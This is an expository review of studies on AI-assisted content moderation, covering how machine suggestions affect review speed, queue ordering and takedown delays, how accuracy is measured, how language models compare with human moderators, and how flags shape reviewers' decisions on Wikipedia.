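Two experiments with video show that a suggestion's effect on speed depends heavily on what the reviewer has to do with it. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers at a university to divide videos into segments and mark any that showed a crime, an accident or a catastrophe. Each person labelled ten videos, five from scratch and five for which software had already proposed segments. Half of the volunteers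 started with the videos that had proposed segments, and the other half started with those that didn't.

The proposals cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. Thirteen of the 18 volunteers were faster with them, with a median improvement of 35%. The advantage grew once volunteers had got used to the tool. In several cases the proposal needed no changes, so the volunteer only had to check and submit it.

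Agreement with the majority was about the same with and without proposals, which suggests that the faster work was no worse. But this is a weak test of bias because half of the people in each majority had seen the proposals. If the proposals had led them all towards the same mistake, the majority decision could have shifted towards it too.

At the advertising company Anoki, AI suggestions slowed reviews. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied staff who check AI-generated product ads for faults such as a garbled label or an extra pocket. Reviewing a 15-second ad took a median of 4.1 minutes when the screen showed problems found by AI and 2.9 minutes when it didn't. The interface required reviewers to accept or reject every finding before they could submit.

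The contrast makes sense because a correct proposal saved the volunteers from creating segments themselves, while each finding at Anoki was an additional question to answer. A moderation tool could have either effect. If it marks the ten seconds of a long video that contain a weapon, the moderator may not have to search for them. If it lists six possible violations and requires an answer to each, it will probably make the review longer.

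The extra time at Anoki wasn't necessarily wasted, since reviewers also marked many more faults when they saw the findings. The comparison is limited because only one of the two people who reviewed without findings had taken part in the earlier round with findings, and Agarwaal and colleagues can't say how many of the extra marks were right.

Speed alone can be a misleading measure of performance, because a reviewer who is losing attention may also get faster. Without findings on screen, the reviewer who worked both ways took a median of 4.4 minutes per ad over the first 20 ads and 1.5 minutes over the last 20. The share of scenes the reviewer marked as showing the product wrongly also fell, from 25% to 12%. Agarwaal and colleagues interpret the drop as fading attention. The later ads may have been better, but the same reviewer had found plenty of faults in them two weeks earlier with the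 findings on screen.

The form of the advice may also affect how long people take to decide. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people in Germany, none recruited as moderators, report illegal posts and choose the law that each one broke. Participants got either a single AI-suggested law with a reason, AI arguments for and against several laws, or no AI help. When the AI was right, people given the single suggestion took a median of 204 seconds, compared with 236 for those given the arguments, although the difference was only borderline significant. When the AI was wrong, 46% of people given the single suggestion still chose the correct law, compared with 74% of those given the arguments. The single suggestion may therefore have saved time partly because people did less of the checking that catches mistakes.

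### Why the average decision gets slower

Even if hints make every decision faster, a filter can raise the average decision time by changing which cases people review. If the cases that are easy for a machine are also quick for a person, the filter leaves people with the slower ones. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) tested whether the same cases are easy for machines and quick for people.

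Davidson showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then judged the same pairs. These language models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and its length in tokens (short pieces of text) shows how much computation a case took.

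People took longer on the pairs that the models reasoned about for longer. Each standard deviation increase in a model's reasoning corresponded to just over one extra second of human time. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer, about 40% of the median time of 11.2 seconds. The models also used over one standard deviation more reasoning on those pairs. Those pairs lacked the most obvious clue, so both people and models had to consider the topic, the target and the context.

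When a platform lets models decide the posts that are easy for them, the posts that leave the moderators' queue tend to be ones people would also have decided quickly. Moderators' average time per post therefore rises, even though no single post takes longer than before.

Davidson suggests using a model's long reasoning as a signal that a case needs human review. The link between reasoning length and human decision time is fairly weak for that purpose. If reasoning lengths followed a bell curve, people would take only about two seconds longer than average on the 10% of post pairs with the longest reasoning. But the experiment used short, similar posts and asked members of the public to choose between two at a time. A real queue also contains obvious spam and long videos in unfamiliar slang, so the gap between easy and hard cases should be wider.

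The change in the mix of posts can hide an improvement in speed. In the invented queue, the average decision took 24 seconds before the filter and 60 afterwards. If tags then saved 7.4% on every remaining post, the average would be about 56 seconds. A manager who compared only the averages would see decisions taking more than twice as long and might blame the tool or the staff. A fair comparison uses similar posts with and without tags, as the Snapchat experiment did.

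### How long a harmful post stays up

Users are affected by how long a post stays up before it is removed, and the seconds a moderator spends deciding are a tiny part of that time. This can be seen on Bluesky, a social network that publishes a log of its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the time of each post with the time of its label for more than ten million labels from 2025.

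Most labels for pornography arrived within ten seconds of the post. The median delay was 8.4 days for "rude", 10.8 days for "threat" and 13 days for "intolerant", labels that Bluesky says people apply by hand. When Bluesky took a post down entirely, the median delay was 8.5 hours.

Almost all of the eight-day delay for rude replies must be waiting, first for someone to notice or report the post and then for a reviewer to reach it, because a reply takes little time to read. These medians leave out harmful posts that never get a label. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six of them.

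Faster decisions can shorten the wait for a reviewer, sometimes by more than one would expect. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, which treats the team as a single reviewer and assumes random arrivals and review times, the average time from arrival to decision is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of posts the team can review per hour and *λ* the number that arrive. If 95 posts arrive per hour and the team can handle 100, a post waits 12 minutes on average, including its review. If tags cut 7.4% from each decision, the team can handle 108, and the average falls to less than five minutes. But if 120 posts arrive per hour, the backlog keeps growing with or without tags.

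For illegal content, most of the delay before takedown seems to occur before anyone notices the post, and faster review can't shorten that part. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, used the EU's public database of moderation decisions to estimate how long posts that platforms classed as illegal stayed up in 2024. The expected delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, where most cases concerned copyright. Yet most platforms report a median response of under 24 hours after being notified. Flags could make the biggest difference before notification, because a classifier can examine a post immediately instead of waiting for a user to report it.

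Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took nine hours or less on average, it prevented at least about 95% of the posts' appearances in users' feeds. With an average delay of one day, removal reduced views of these posts by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it had almost no effect. The exact thresholds depend on the assumption that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, which is unlikely to be true of every type of illegal post.

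In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied Facebook posts that disappeared from the pages of news publishers and others around the time of the US Capitol riot in January 2021. Posts had usually received most of their engagement before the typical removal, so removals that looked fast were often late.

### Which post comes first

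Posts gather views while they wait for review, so the order of the queue can matter more than the speed of each decision. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), platforms can consider how long each review is likely to take when they rank posts, as well as severity and predicted views.

Suppose one reviewer has 11 posts to check, all of which break the rules. One viral post gains 1,000 views a minute and takes three minutes to review. The other ten each gain 10 views a minute and take 30 seconds to review.

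| Order of review | Total review time | Average time to removal | Views before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary posts first | 8 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 8,275 |
| Viral post first | 8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 3,575 |

Reviewing the viral post first cuts views by 57%, although the average post stays up longer and the reviewer works no faster. A platform that rewarded a low average time to removal would encourage reviewers not to review the viral post first, even though that leads to more views.

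In practice, the platform has to predict how many views a post will get. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) notes that this number becomes clearer as the post circulates. Waiting a little can therefore avoid a review of a post that was never going to spread, but it risks a late response to one that does. Ranking by views also tends to leave unpopular posts at the back of the queue. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulation of moderation queues and includes a formula that raises a post's priority the longer it waits.

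Volunteer moderators often choose the order in which they review posts. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), some Reddit moderators said they worked from newest to oldest, to deal with conversations that were still active, while others started with the oldest. One reviewed user reports before anything a machine had filtered. For these moderators, a flag may have little effect on how soon they see a post.

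Platforms can also make the decision less urgent. Truong and colleagues suggest reducing the visibility of a doubtful post until someone has assessed it. Fewer people would then see a harmful post while it waits, so the reviewer could spend a minute on it instead of 18 seconds. But users whose harmless posts were wrongly flagged would also reach fewer people until a reviewer cleared the posts, which could take days in a long queue.

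## Accuracy: reviewers, machines and the two together

Platforms measure the accuracy of a moderation decision by comparing it with a reference answer, which is nearly always another human judgement. This may be a policy expert's verdict, the majority verdict of several reviewers or the outcome of an appeal. The same decisions can get very different accuracy scores depending on which one the platform uses.

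### One set of decisions, three scores

Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts and removes 100. The policy allows threats that are obviously jokes, but most of the platform's moderators remove them. A policy expert rereads all 1,000 posts and finds 30 wrong removals, mostly of jokes, and 20 missed violations. Three colleagues also reread them and, by majority vote, would have left up only five of the removed posts and taken down ten of the others. Of the users whose posts were removed, 20 appeal and eight win.

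| Reference answer (invented example) | Wrong removals found | Missed violations found | Accuracy | Precision of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy expert | 30 | 20 | 95% | 70% |
| Majority of three colleagues | 5 | 10 | 98.5% | 95% |
| Appeals | 8 | 0 | 99.2% | 92% |

The majority vote doesn't expose the mistake about jokes because the colleagues make it too. Appeals leave out users who had a good case but didn't appeal, as well as violations that stayed up. The expert comes closest to the written policy but is slow and expensive. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when violations are rare. By the expert's count, 90 of the 1,000 posts break the rules, so a moderator who removed nothing would be 91% accurate.

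Pinterest measures agreement between reviewers separately from agreement with experts. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, call the first reliability and the second correctness, which they check against a "golden set" of posts labelled by specialists. Their measure of reliability is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the share of posts on which two reviewers agree and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who each remove a random 10% of posts will agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Low reliability suggests that the policy is unclear or the training poor. High reliability with low correctness, as with the jokes, suggests that reviewers share a misunderstanding.

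People often disagree about whether language is abusive. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects earlier results on agreement, using measures like kappa, which correct for chance. Agreement was 0.5 among annotators of Wikipedia comments, 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, and 0.25 among people who rated tweets on a four-point scale. African American and LGBTQ raters also rated comments as more toxic than a control group did, so a majority verdict depends on who is on the panel.

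Some of this disagreement is only apparent. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question once the researchers corrected errors and counted different but compatible answers as agreement. Most of the remaining disagreements were about how to interpret the comment. No classifier can match every annotator on such comments, and a score that treats one annotator's label as the truth hides the disagreement. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes disagreement deconvolution, a method that estimates a model's performance after allowing for variation between annotators.

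### Google's hints for video reviewers

Reviewers of long videos can also be wrong because they don't have time to watch everything. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, describe a Google system for this problem. Reviewers have to find the parts of a video that break a rule and name the policy that each part breaks, out of hundreds. The system works as follows:

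1. Reviewers mark the segments that break a rule, and these become training examples for the policy in question.
2. A model learns from the images and sound to give a separate score for each policy. On a new video, it moves a window of fixed length forward one frame at a time and scores every position.
3. In the first version, reviewers saw the scores as line graphs along the video's timeline and could jump to a peak. To avoid clutter, the screen showed graphs for only seven policies.
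4. In the second version, the software turned high scores into segments and placed them on the timeline in advance. It chose the threshold with the highest recall that kept precision at 40% or more, merged segments that were close together, ranked them by score and severity, and showed only the top few. This version covered 18 policies.
5. Reviewers accept or reject each suggested segment and add any that the model missed. Their labels then help to retrain the model.

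With a minimum precision of 40%, up to 60% of the suggestions can be wrong. This is acceptable because reviewers can easily reject a wrong suggestion, as in the face-marking experiment.

To test the hints, Google had one expert and two ordinary reviewers judge each video independently. The experts came from a group of 150 quality-assurance staff without productivity targets, and the ordinary reviewers came from a group of 400 with such targets. Google treated the expert's decision as correct. The first two rows below cover a sample of all videos, and the last two cover only videos with a hint from the model.

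| Change | Videos | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graphs added, all videos | 3,456 | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Pre-filled segments added to the graphs, all videos | 2,914 | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Line graphs added, videos with hints | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Pre-filled segments added to the graphs, videos with hints | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 10% could take precision from 60% to 66%. Deodhar and colleagues give neither the starting levels nor margins of error. Between 13% and 20% of the videos with hints broke a rule, so the largest gain in recall was measured on roughly 90 to 140 violating videos. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single figure. Part of the second version's advantage came from covering more policies. For violence, expanding the hints from two policies to nine raised recall by 35%.

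The line graphs cut review time for violating videos by about 14% for those longer than ten minutes and 20% for those longer than half an hour. Adding the pre-filled segments made reviews take 3% longer, but reviewers marked 24% more segments per video. Google therefore used the version with pre-filled segments to get more detailed decisions rather than to save time.

One weakness is that the experts may have seen the hints too. Deodhar and colleagues describe them as "looking beyond ML-hints", which suggests that they did. If a hint led an expert and the ordinary reviewers to make the same mistake, they would agree more often, and this would raise the measured accuracy. But reviewers accepted only 35% of the suggested segments, and 56% of the segments they submitted overlapped with no suggestion, so they were not simply following the hints.

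Within three months of introducing the line graphs, Google had 12% to 13% more examples of violations in three policy areas, and these extra labels improved the model. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds, rose by 4.9% for nudity, 5.9% for sexually suggestive content and 8.6% for illegal acts. Google measured this on labels people had made without pre-filled segments, so that the model's suggestions could not inflate its score.

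Rejections should help further because a rejected segment is a definite negative example. When a reviewer marks nothing in part of a video, that part may be harmless or the reviewer may not have watched it. The published gains come from the version without a reject button, so they don't show how much rejections add.

### When a person and a flag beat both alone

Google's hints improved accuracy, but Snapchat's tags made no significant difference. This is probably because Snapchat's moderators read each post in full anyway, while a hint in a long video can point reviewers to something they would have missed.

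A person and a machine together can be more accurate than either alone only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which is right when they disagree. Suppose a machine misjudges 10 posts out of 100, a moderator misjudges 15, and three of these are the same posts. They disagree on 19 posts, and the machine is right on 12 of them and the moderator on seven. Choosing the correct verdict every time they disagree would give 97% accuracy. Always following the machine already gives 90%, so the moderator improves on it only by choosing correctly in more than 12 of the 19 disagreements. A supervising moderator who chooses correctly in fewer than 12 makes the system less accurate than the machine alone.

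The machine's confidence can help with this choice if its scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 really do break the rules. If the score is *x*, a machine that picks the likelier answer is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see the score *x*. The best accuracy available at that score is then

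*W*(*x*) = max {*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}.

If *V*(*x*) is the largest of the three, a person should decide. Otherwise the machine should.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed this approach in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and tested it on fact-checking. They call *V* a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows *V* and how often each score occurs can predict the accuracy of any division of work without testing each one. The shape of *V* also determines how much detail to show people. If the curve is convex, people do better on average with exact scores than with one average score for a whole group of cases.

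The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the software words or calculates it.

### Testing the division of work

The statements came from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements while seeing the calibrated probabilities. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a larger prize.

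Overall, people who saw the AI's score were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but there were large differences depending on the probability the AI gave. When it gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. People did better than the AI for probabilities between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range.

In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested five ways to divide the work. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement.

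| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People, with the exact score | 72.3% |
| People, with only a low, middle or high score | 72.5% |
| AI alone, for comparison | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people without individual scores on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people with exact scores on the rest | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from choosing which cases to give people. Showing them the AI's score on those cases added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The score is much more useful if a person has to make every decision, perhaps because the law requires it. In that arrangement it raised accuracy by 3.5 points, though people still did slightly worse than the AI alone, mainly because they relied too much on their own information.

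In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly by itself. The best division of cases between people and Sol would send 13.9% to people and raise accuracy by 0.4 points. For GPT-4o on the same sample, the corresponding figures were 45.5% and 2.3 points. Each additional correct answer would therefore take about 35 human judgements with Sol, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's score, accuracy would fall to 83%.

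These figures are predictions that combine the new model's scores with the behaviour of the 2024 participants. The reference labels also limit their precision. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol and the database differed and found that 12 of the database's labels were wrong or ambiguous, so a gain of 0.4 points is too small to interpret.

Trained moderators may add more than this, because they know the policy and perhaps the slang, whereas the participants were members of the public. The experiment also treated all errors as equally bad, but a platform would consider a missed death threat worse than a deleted joke. The method allows errors to be weighted differently. A platform can estimate *V* from its own records, without a new experiment, if its moderators already see calibrated scores and experts check a random sample of their decisions. It would probably need separate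 curves for different languages and types of content.

The assumption behind the method held only approximately. People without scores did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the cases on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. This matters when a platform judges its staff, because a filter that removes easy cases lowers moderators' measured accuracy even if their judgement is as good as before. For the moderators in India, a better filter could make the 95% accuracy target harder to meet.

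### Letting people choose where the model may act

Confidence thresholds can fail when a platform applies a classifier to posts unlike its training data, because the classifier's scores can become unreliable. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tried it on Reddit, where its F1 score fell from about 80% to about 60%. Even when it flagged only comments it scored above 0.93, just 58% of its flags on Reddit were right. The researchers had also tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

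Their alternative, conditional delegation, has people decide in advance where to trust the model. In the experiment, participants did this by choosing keywords. The system flags a comment only if it contains one of those words and the model predicts that it is toxic. An ordinary keyword rule, like those Reddit moderators write for AutoModerator, flags every comment containing the word. Conditional delegation can therefore use very common words. For example, a rule that flagged every comment containing "you" would be useless, but the model was good at telling whether a Wikipedia comment used "you" in a personal attack.

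Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers and gave half of them Wikipedia comments and half Reddit comments. Each person wrote at least ten rules. Some wrote ordinary keyword rules without any model. The others could see the model's predictions as they searched for words. Some of these people also saw the words behind each prediction highlighted, and some saw both the highlighting and a list of the words that most often influenced the model.

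On both sites, the model was more precise within the regions people chose than on its own. On Wikipedia, conditional delegation also outperformed ordinary keyword rules, so people and the model together did better than either separately. On Reddit, conditional delegation did no better than ordinary rules, and people who saw the list of influential words did worse. The list had led them towards common swear words that Reddit users often write without attacking anyone.

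Delegation can thus limit the damage from a weak model but can't make the model itself more accurate. It also leaves comments outside the chosen regions untouched. That may suit volunteers with little time, but a platform trying to find every threat would need another way to check the rest. These results come from crowdworkers who didn't know the communities, and from a model that is now old. Moderators who know how their members talk would probably choose better rules. A platform could also combine the two approaches by automatically removing only posts that have a high score and belong to a type on which people have checked the model's record.

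### Language models against moderators

How much work to leave to people also depends on how they compare with current models under the same policy. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues had reviewers and language models label posts under the company's adult-content policy, then compared all the labels with the specialists' golden set. They report each result as the difference, in percentage points, from that of a single non-expert reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts wrongly labelled as violations.

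| Labeller | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced instructions | +0.9 | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, instructions to limit false positives | −5.8 | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced instructions | −3.2 | −10.9 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced instructions | −6.9 | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

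With balanced instructions, GPT-5 was about as accurate as one reviewer, but it caught more violations and wrongly flagged more harmless posts. Different instructions changed its recall by almost 24 points, far more than the difference in accuracy between the model and the reviewer. Three reviewers were more accurate than any of the models and had higher precision and recall than a single reviewer, but they required three times the labour.

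The golden set contains roughly equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, while nearly everything in ordinary traffic is harmless. Among 10,000 posts of which 1% break the rules, raising recall by one percentage point catches one more violation, but raising the false positive rate by one point adds 99 wrong flags. The false positive rate would be lower in ordinary traffic than in the test, because Pinterest deliberately included many borderline posts in the set. Even so, the model might suit a first filter better than automatic removal. Pinterest has switched from three reviewers to a language model for estimating prevalence, which cut the cost by a factor of more than 30.

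Professional reviewers were more accurate than AI models in a test by Zefr, a company that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the reviewers with six models on 1,500 videos that covered drugs and alcohol, covered death and military conflict, or were made for children. The reviewers had an F1 score of 98%, while the best models, two versions of Gemini 2.0, reached 91%. The larger version found slightly more of the relevant videos than the reviewers did, but 16% of its positive answers were wrong, compared with 2% of theirs. Reviewing all the videos cost $974 with people and $56 with that model.

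The design favoured the reviewers, because their own labels served as the reference and a senior colleague checked only a sample. If a reviewer made a mistake that nobody checked, a model that labelled the video correctly would have been marked wrong. In one case the senior colleague checked, every model had correctly put a video about a fictional serial killer in the death category, but the reviewer had not.

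The models' results varied by type of content. GPT-4o found 92% of the videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco, but only 64% of those about death, injury and military conflict. The models were generally worse in languages other than English. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, which Levi and colleagues attribute partly to the word "addiction".

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on Bluesky posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 60%, compared with 22% for Bluesky's combination of software and human moderators. Bluesky's labels in the sample were all correct, but Bluesky missed most of the harmful posts. Gemini found about two-thirds of all the harmful posts, but 45% of its flags were wrong. The sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so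 these scores are imprecise.

Many of the missed posts may never have reached a moderator, so this result doesn't show that Gemini judges posts better than a moderator does. When the researchers tested posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the models and Bluesky had almost identical F1 scores, 92% and 91%. The researchers assigned the reference labels themselves. They agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.81) but were not Bluesky's policy experts.

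In the same experiment, adding specific rules and exceptions to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. People may find that much detail harder to use, since Meta's policy runs to more than 26,000 words by the researchers' count. Even with the added detail, Gemma 4 often labelled a post "rude" when Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, because Gemma applied the definition of rudeness and Qwen applied the exceptions to it.

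### Where average scores mislead

An average score can hide poor results in particular languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that multilingual models work substantially better in English, partly because they learn from far more English text. On a collection of hate speech datasets in 15 African languages, performance varied strongly between languages. Most safety tests also leave out text that mixes languages, such as Hindi and English in one sentence, although many people write this way.

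Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility, are difficult to moderate even in English. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared several moderation models with human annotators on posts containing such words. WildGuard, a model built to detect harmful text, had the lowest accuracy, 37%. Llama Guard 3, a similar tool from Meta, assigned largely the same categories of harm to reclaimed and derogatory uses. Some models recognised reclaimed use reasonably well when asked to identify it, but still tended to treat the posts as hateful or toxic.

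Errors like these are hard to correct in a system based on confidence. If a model gives a reclaimed slur a score of 0.99, the platform removes the post automatically, and a moderator who would have understood it never sees it. The platform can find such errors only if experts who know the language and the community also check a random sample of the model's most confident decisions.

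## Influence: how a flag changes the reviewer's judgement

A flag can affect a reviewer's decision in three ways. It can direct attention, so that the reviewer opens a post or notices a phrase they would have missed. It can supply evidence, because a flag from a machine that is usually right gives some reason to think the post breaks a rule. Or it can replace judgement, when the reviewer removes the post because the machine flagged it, without properly assessing it. Only the third is over-reliance, but all three make reviewers agree with the machine more often.

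A reviewer can use a flag as evidence without over-relying on it. Suppose 80% of the posts with a certain flag are real threats and the rest are jokes, so the odds of a threat are 4 to 1. The reviewer judges the wording of one post to be three times as likely in a joke as in a threat. The odds fall to 4 to 3, a 57% chance of a threat. For a second post, whose wording is nine times as likely in a joke, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a 31% chance. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should remove the first post and leave up the second. A reviewer who removes both is ignoring their own reading. In practice the flag should count for somewhat less than this, because the flag and the reviewer's judgement are based on the same words.

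A rise in overall accuracy can hide over-reliance on flags. Suppose flags are wrong on 100 posts out of 1,000. Without flags, reviewers judge 85 of those 100 correctly, and 800 of the other 900. With flags, they judge 65 and 860 correctly. Accuracy rises from 88.5% to 92.5%, although reviewers now make 20 more mistakes on the posts with wrong flags. To detect this, a platform has to compare decisions on similar posts with and without the flag.

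### A natural experiment on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's flags allow a comparison of this kind on a very large scale. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Editors who check recent changes could switch on RCFilters, a tool that puts coloured dots beside edits that may be damaging. The dots depend on a score between 0 and 1 from ORES, a machine learning system that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. A yellow dot means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging".

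Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If the orange threshold is 0.60, an edit that scores 0.601 gets an orange dot and one that scores 0.599 doesn't, but the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. Editors have little control over which side of the threshold their edits fall on, so whether an edit near the threshold gets flagged is close to random.

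The study used only edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold. For these, it modelled the probability *P* that someone other than the author would undo, or revert, the edit within 48 hours:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × *d* + *τ* × *F* + *g* × *d* × *F*,

where *d* is the edit's distance from the threshold, *F* is 1 for edits above it and 0 for those below, and *a* allows for the usual rate of reverts in each language. The terms with *b* and *g* let reverts rise gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side. Any sudden jump at the threshold goes into *τ*, which is the effect of the flag.

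| Flag | Edits near the threshold | Reverted, just below | Reverted, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 14.2 million | 5.7% | 17% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 2.3 million | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 395,000 | 73% | 80% |

The percentages are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, but the increases in odds come from all 23 editions. The yellow flag multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4 (*τ* = 1.23). RCFilters hides yellow flags by default, so many of the most active reviewers had presumably switched them on.

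The method assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. This is doubtful for the red flag, because on some editions bots automatically revert edits that pass that score. The results also apply only to edits near the thresholds, so they don't show what happened to the total number of reverts when Wikipedia introduced the tool. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to measure that too, but reverts varied too much over time.

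### Better judgement or deference?

Almost identical edits had a 25% chance of being reverted without the orange flag and a 47% chance with it. Either reviewers leave many damaging edits in place without a flag, or they revert many good edits because of the flag, or both.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers counted contested reverts, in which a third editor restored the edit. If flags led people to undo edits without thinking, other editors should contest a larger share of the reverts. For edits by people without an account, that share instead fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. There was no clear change at the yellow threshold.

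The total number of contested reverts still rose. Near the orange threshold, the flag raised reverts of unregistered editors from 335 to 502 per 1,000 edits. Given the contested shares, that means about 10 contested reverts without the flag and 14 with it. If the original 335 were contested at the old rate, only about 2.3% of the extra 167 were contested. The extra reverts therefore seem no worse than the usual ones, although these differences are small and uncertain.

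This is more consistent with reviewers paying better attention than with them deferring blindly to the flag. Reviewers also left alone about 83% of edits just above the yellow threshold and more than half of those just above the orange one, though they may not have seen some of them. But contested reverts are a weak measure of mistakes. A revert is contested only if a third editor notices it and cares enough to reverse it. That editor may see the same flag, which could discourage them from correcting a mistake it caused. A better test would ask experienced editors to judge a sample of edits from both sides of the threshold without seeing the flags or what happened to the edits.

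Paid moderators with an assigned queue have to decide on every post, flagged or not, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers choose what to open from a long list. A flag can direct a paid moderator's attention within a long video but doesn't affect whether they open it, so we expect a smaller effect than on Wikipedia.

### Which editors the flags affected

Wikipedia reviewers can see whether an editor has an account, and they tend to be more suspicious of editors who don't. Unregistered editors do cause more damage on average, but this suspicion can lead reviewers to undo good edits by unregistered editors and overlook bad ones by registered editors. Flags could reduce the problem by drawing attention to the edit itself.

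| Reverted | Yellow: just below | Yellow: just above | Orange: just below | Orange: just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the orange threshold, the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors was 18 percentage points without the flag and about 6 with it. At the yellow threshold, it was 9 without the flag and 5 with it. The flag narrowed the gap by raising reverts of registered editors more; it did not reduce reverts of unregistered editors. At the red threshold, however, the flag raised the odds of a revert slightly more for unregistered editors.

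ORES was biased against unregistered editors, overstating how likely their edits were to be damaging. At the same score, their edits should therefore have been slightly better than those of registered editors. Without a flag, reviewers still undid unregistered editors' edits two to three times as often. This suggests that reviewers relied on registration status, and that even a biased flag can make the final decisions more equal.

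A second comparison gave the opposite result. Registered editors can create a user page, a kind of profile, and most committed editors do so early on. Near the yellow threshold, the flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap grew from under 2 percentage points to almost 11. At the orange and red thresholds, the study found no clear difference in the flag's effect on the two groups. It also found no detectable effect of flags on how often people contested reverts of editors without user pages.

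TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that reviewers were not especially suspicious of editors without user pages to begin with, so the flags had little unfairness to correct. ORES was also somewhat biased against this group, so their flagged edits may have been less damaging than other editors'. The flag and the missing page may also reinforce each other, because a reviewer who is unsure about a flagged edit checks who made it. The study can't separate these explanations because only the flags were close to random, and editors with and without user pages differ in many other ways.

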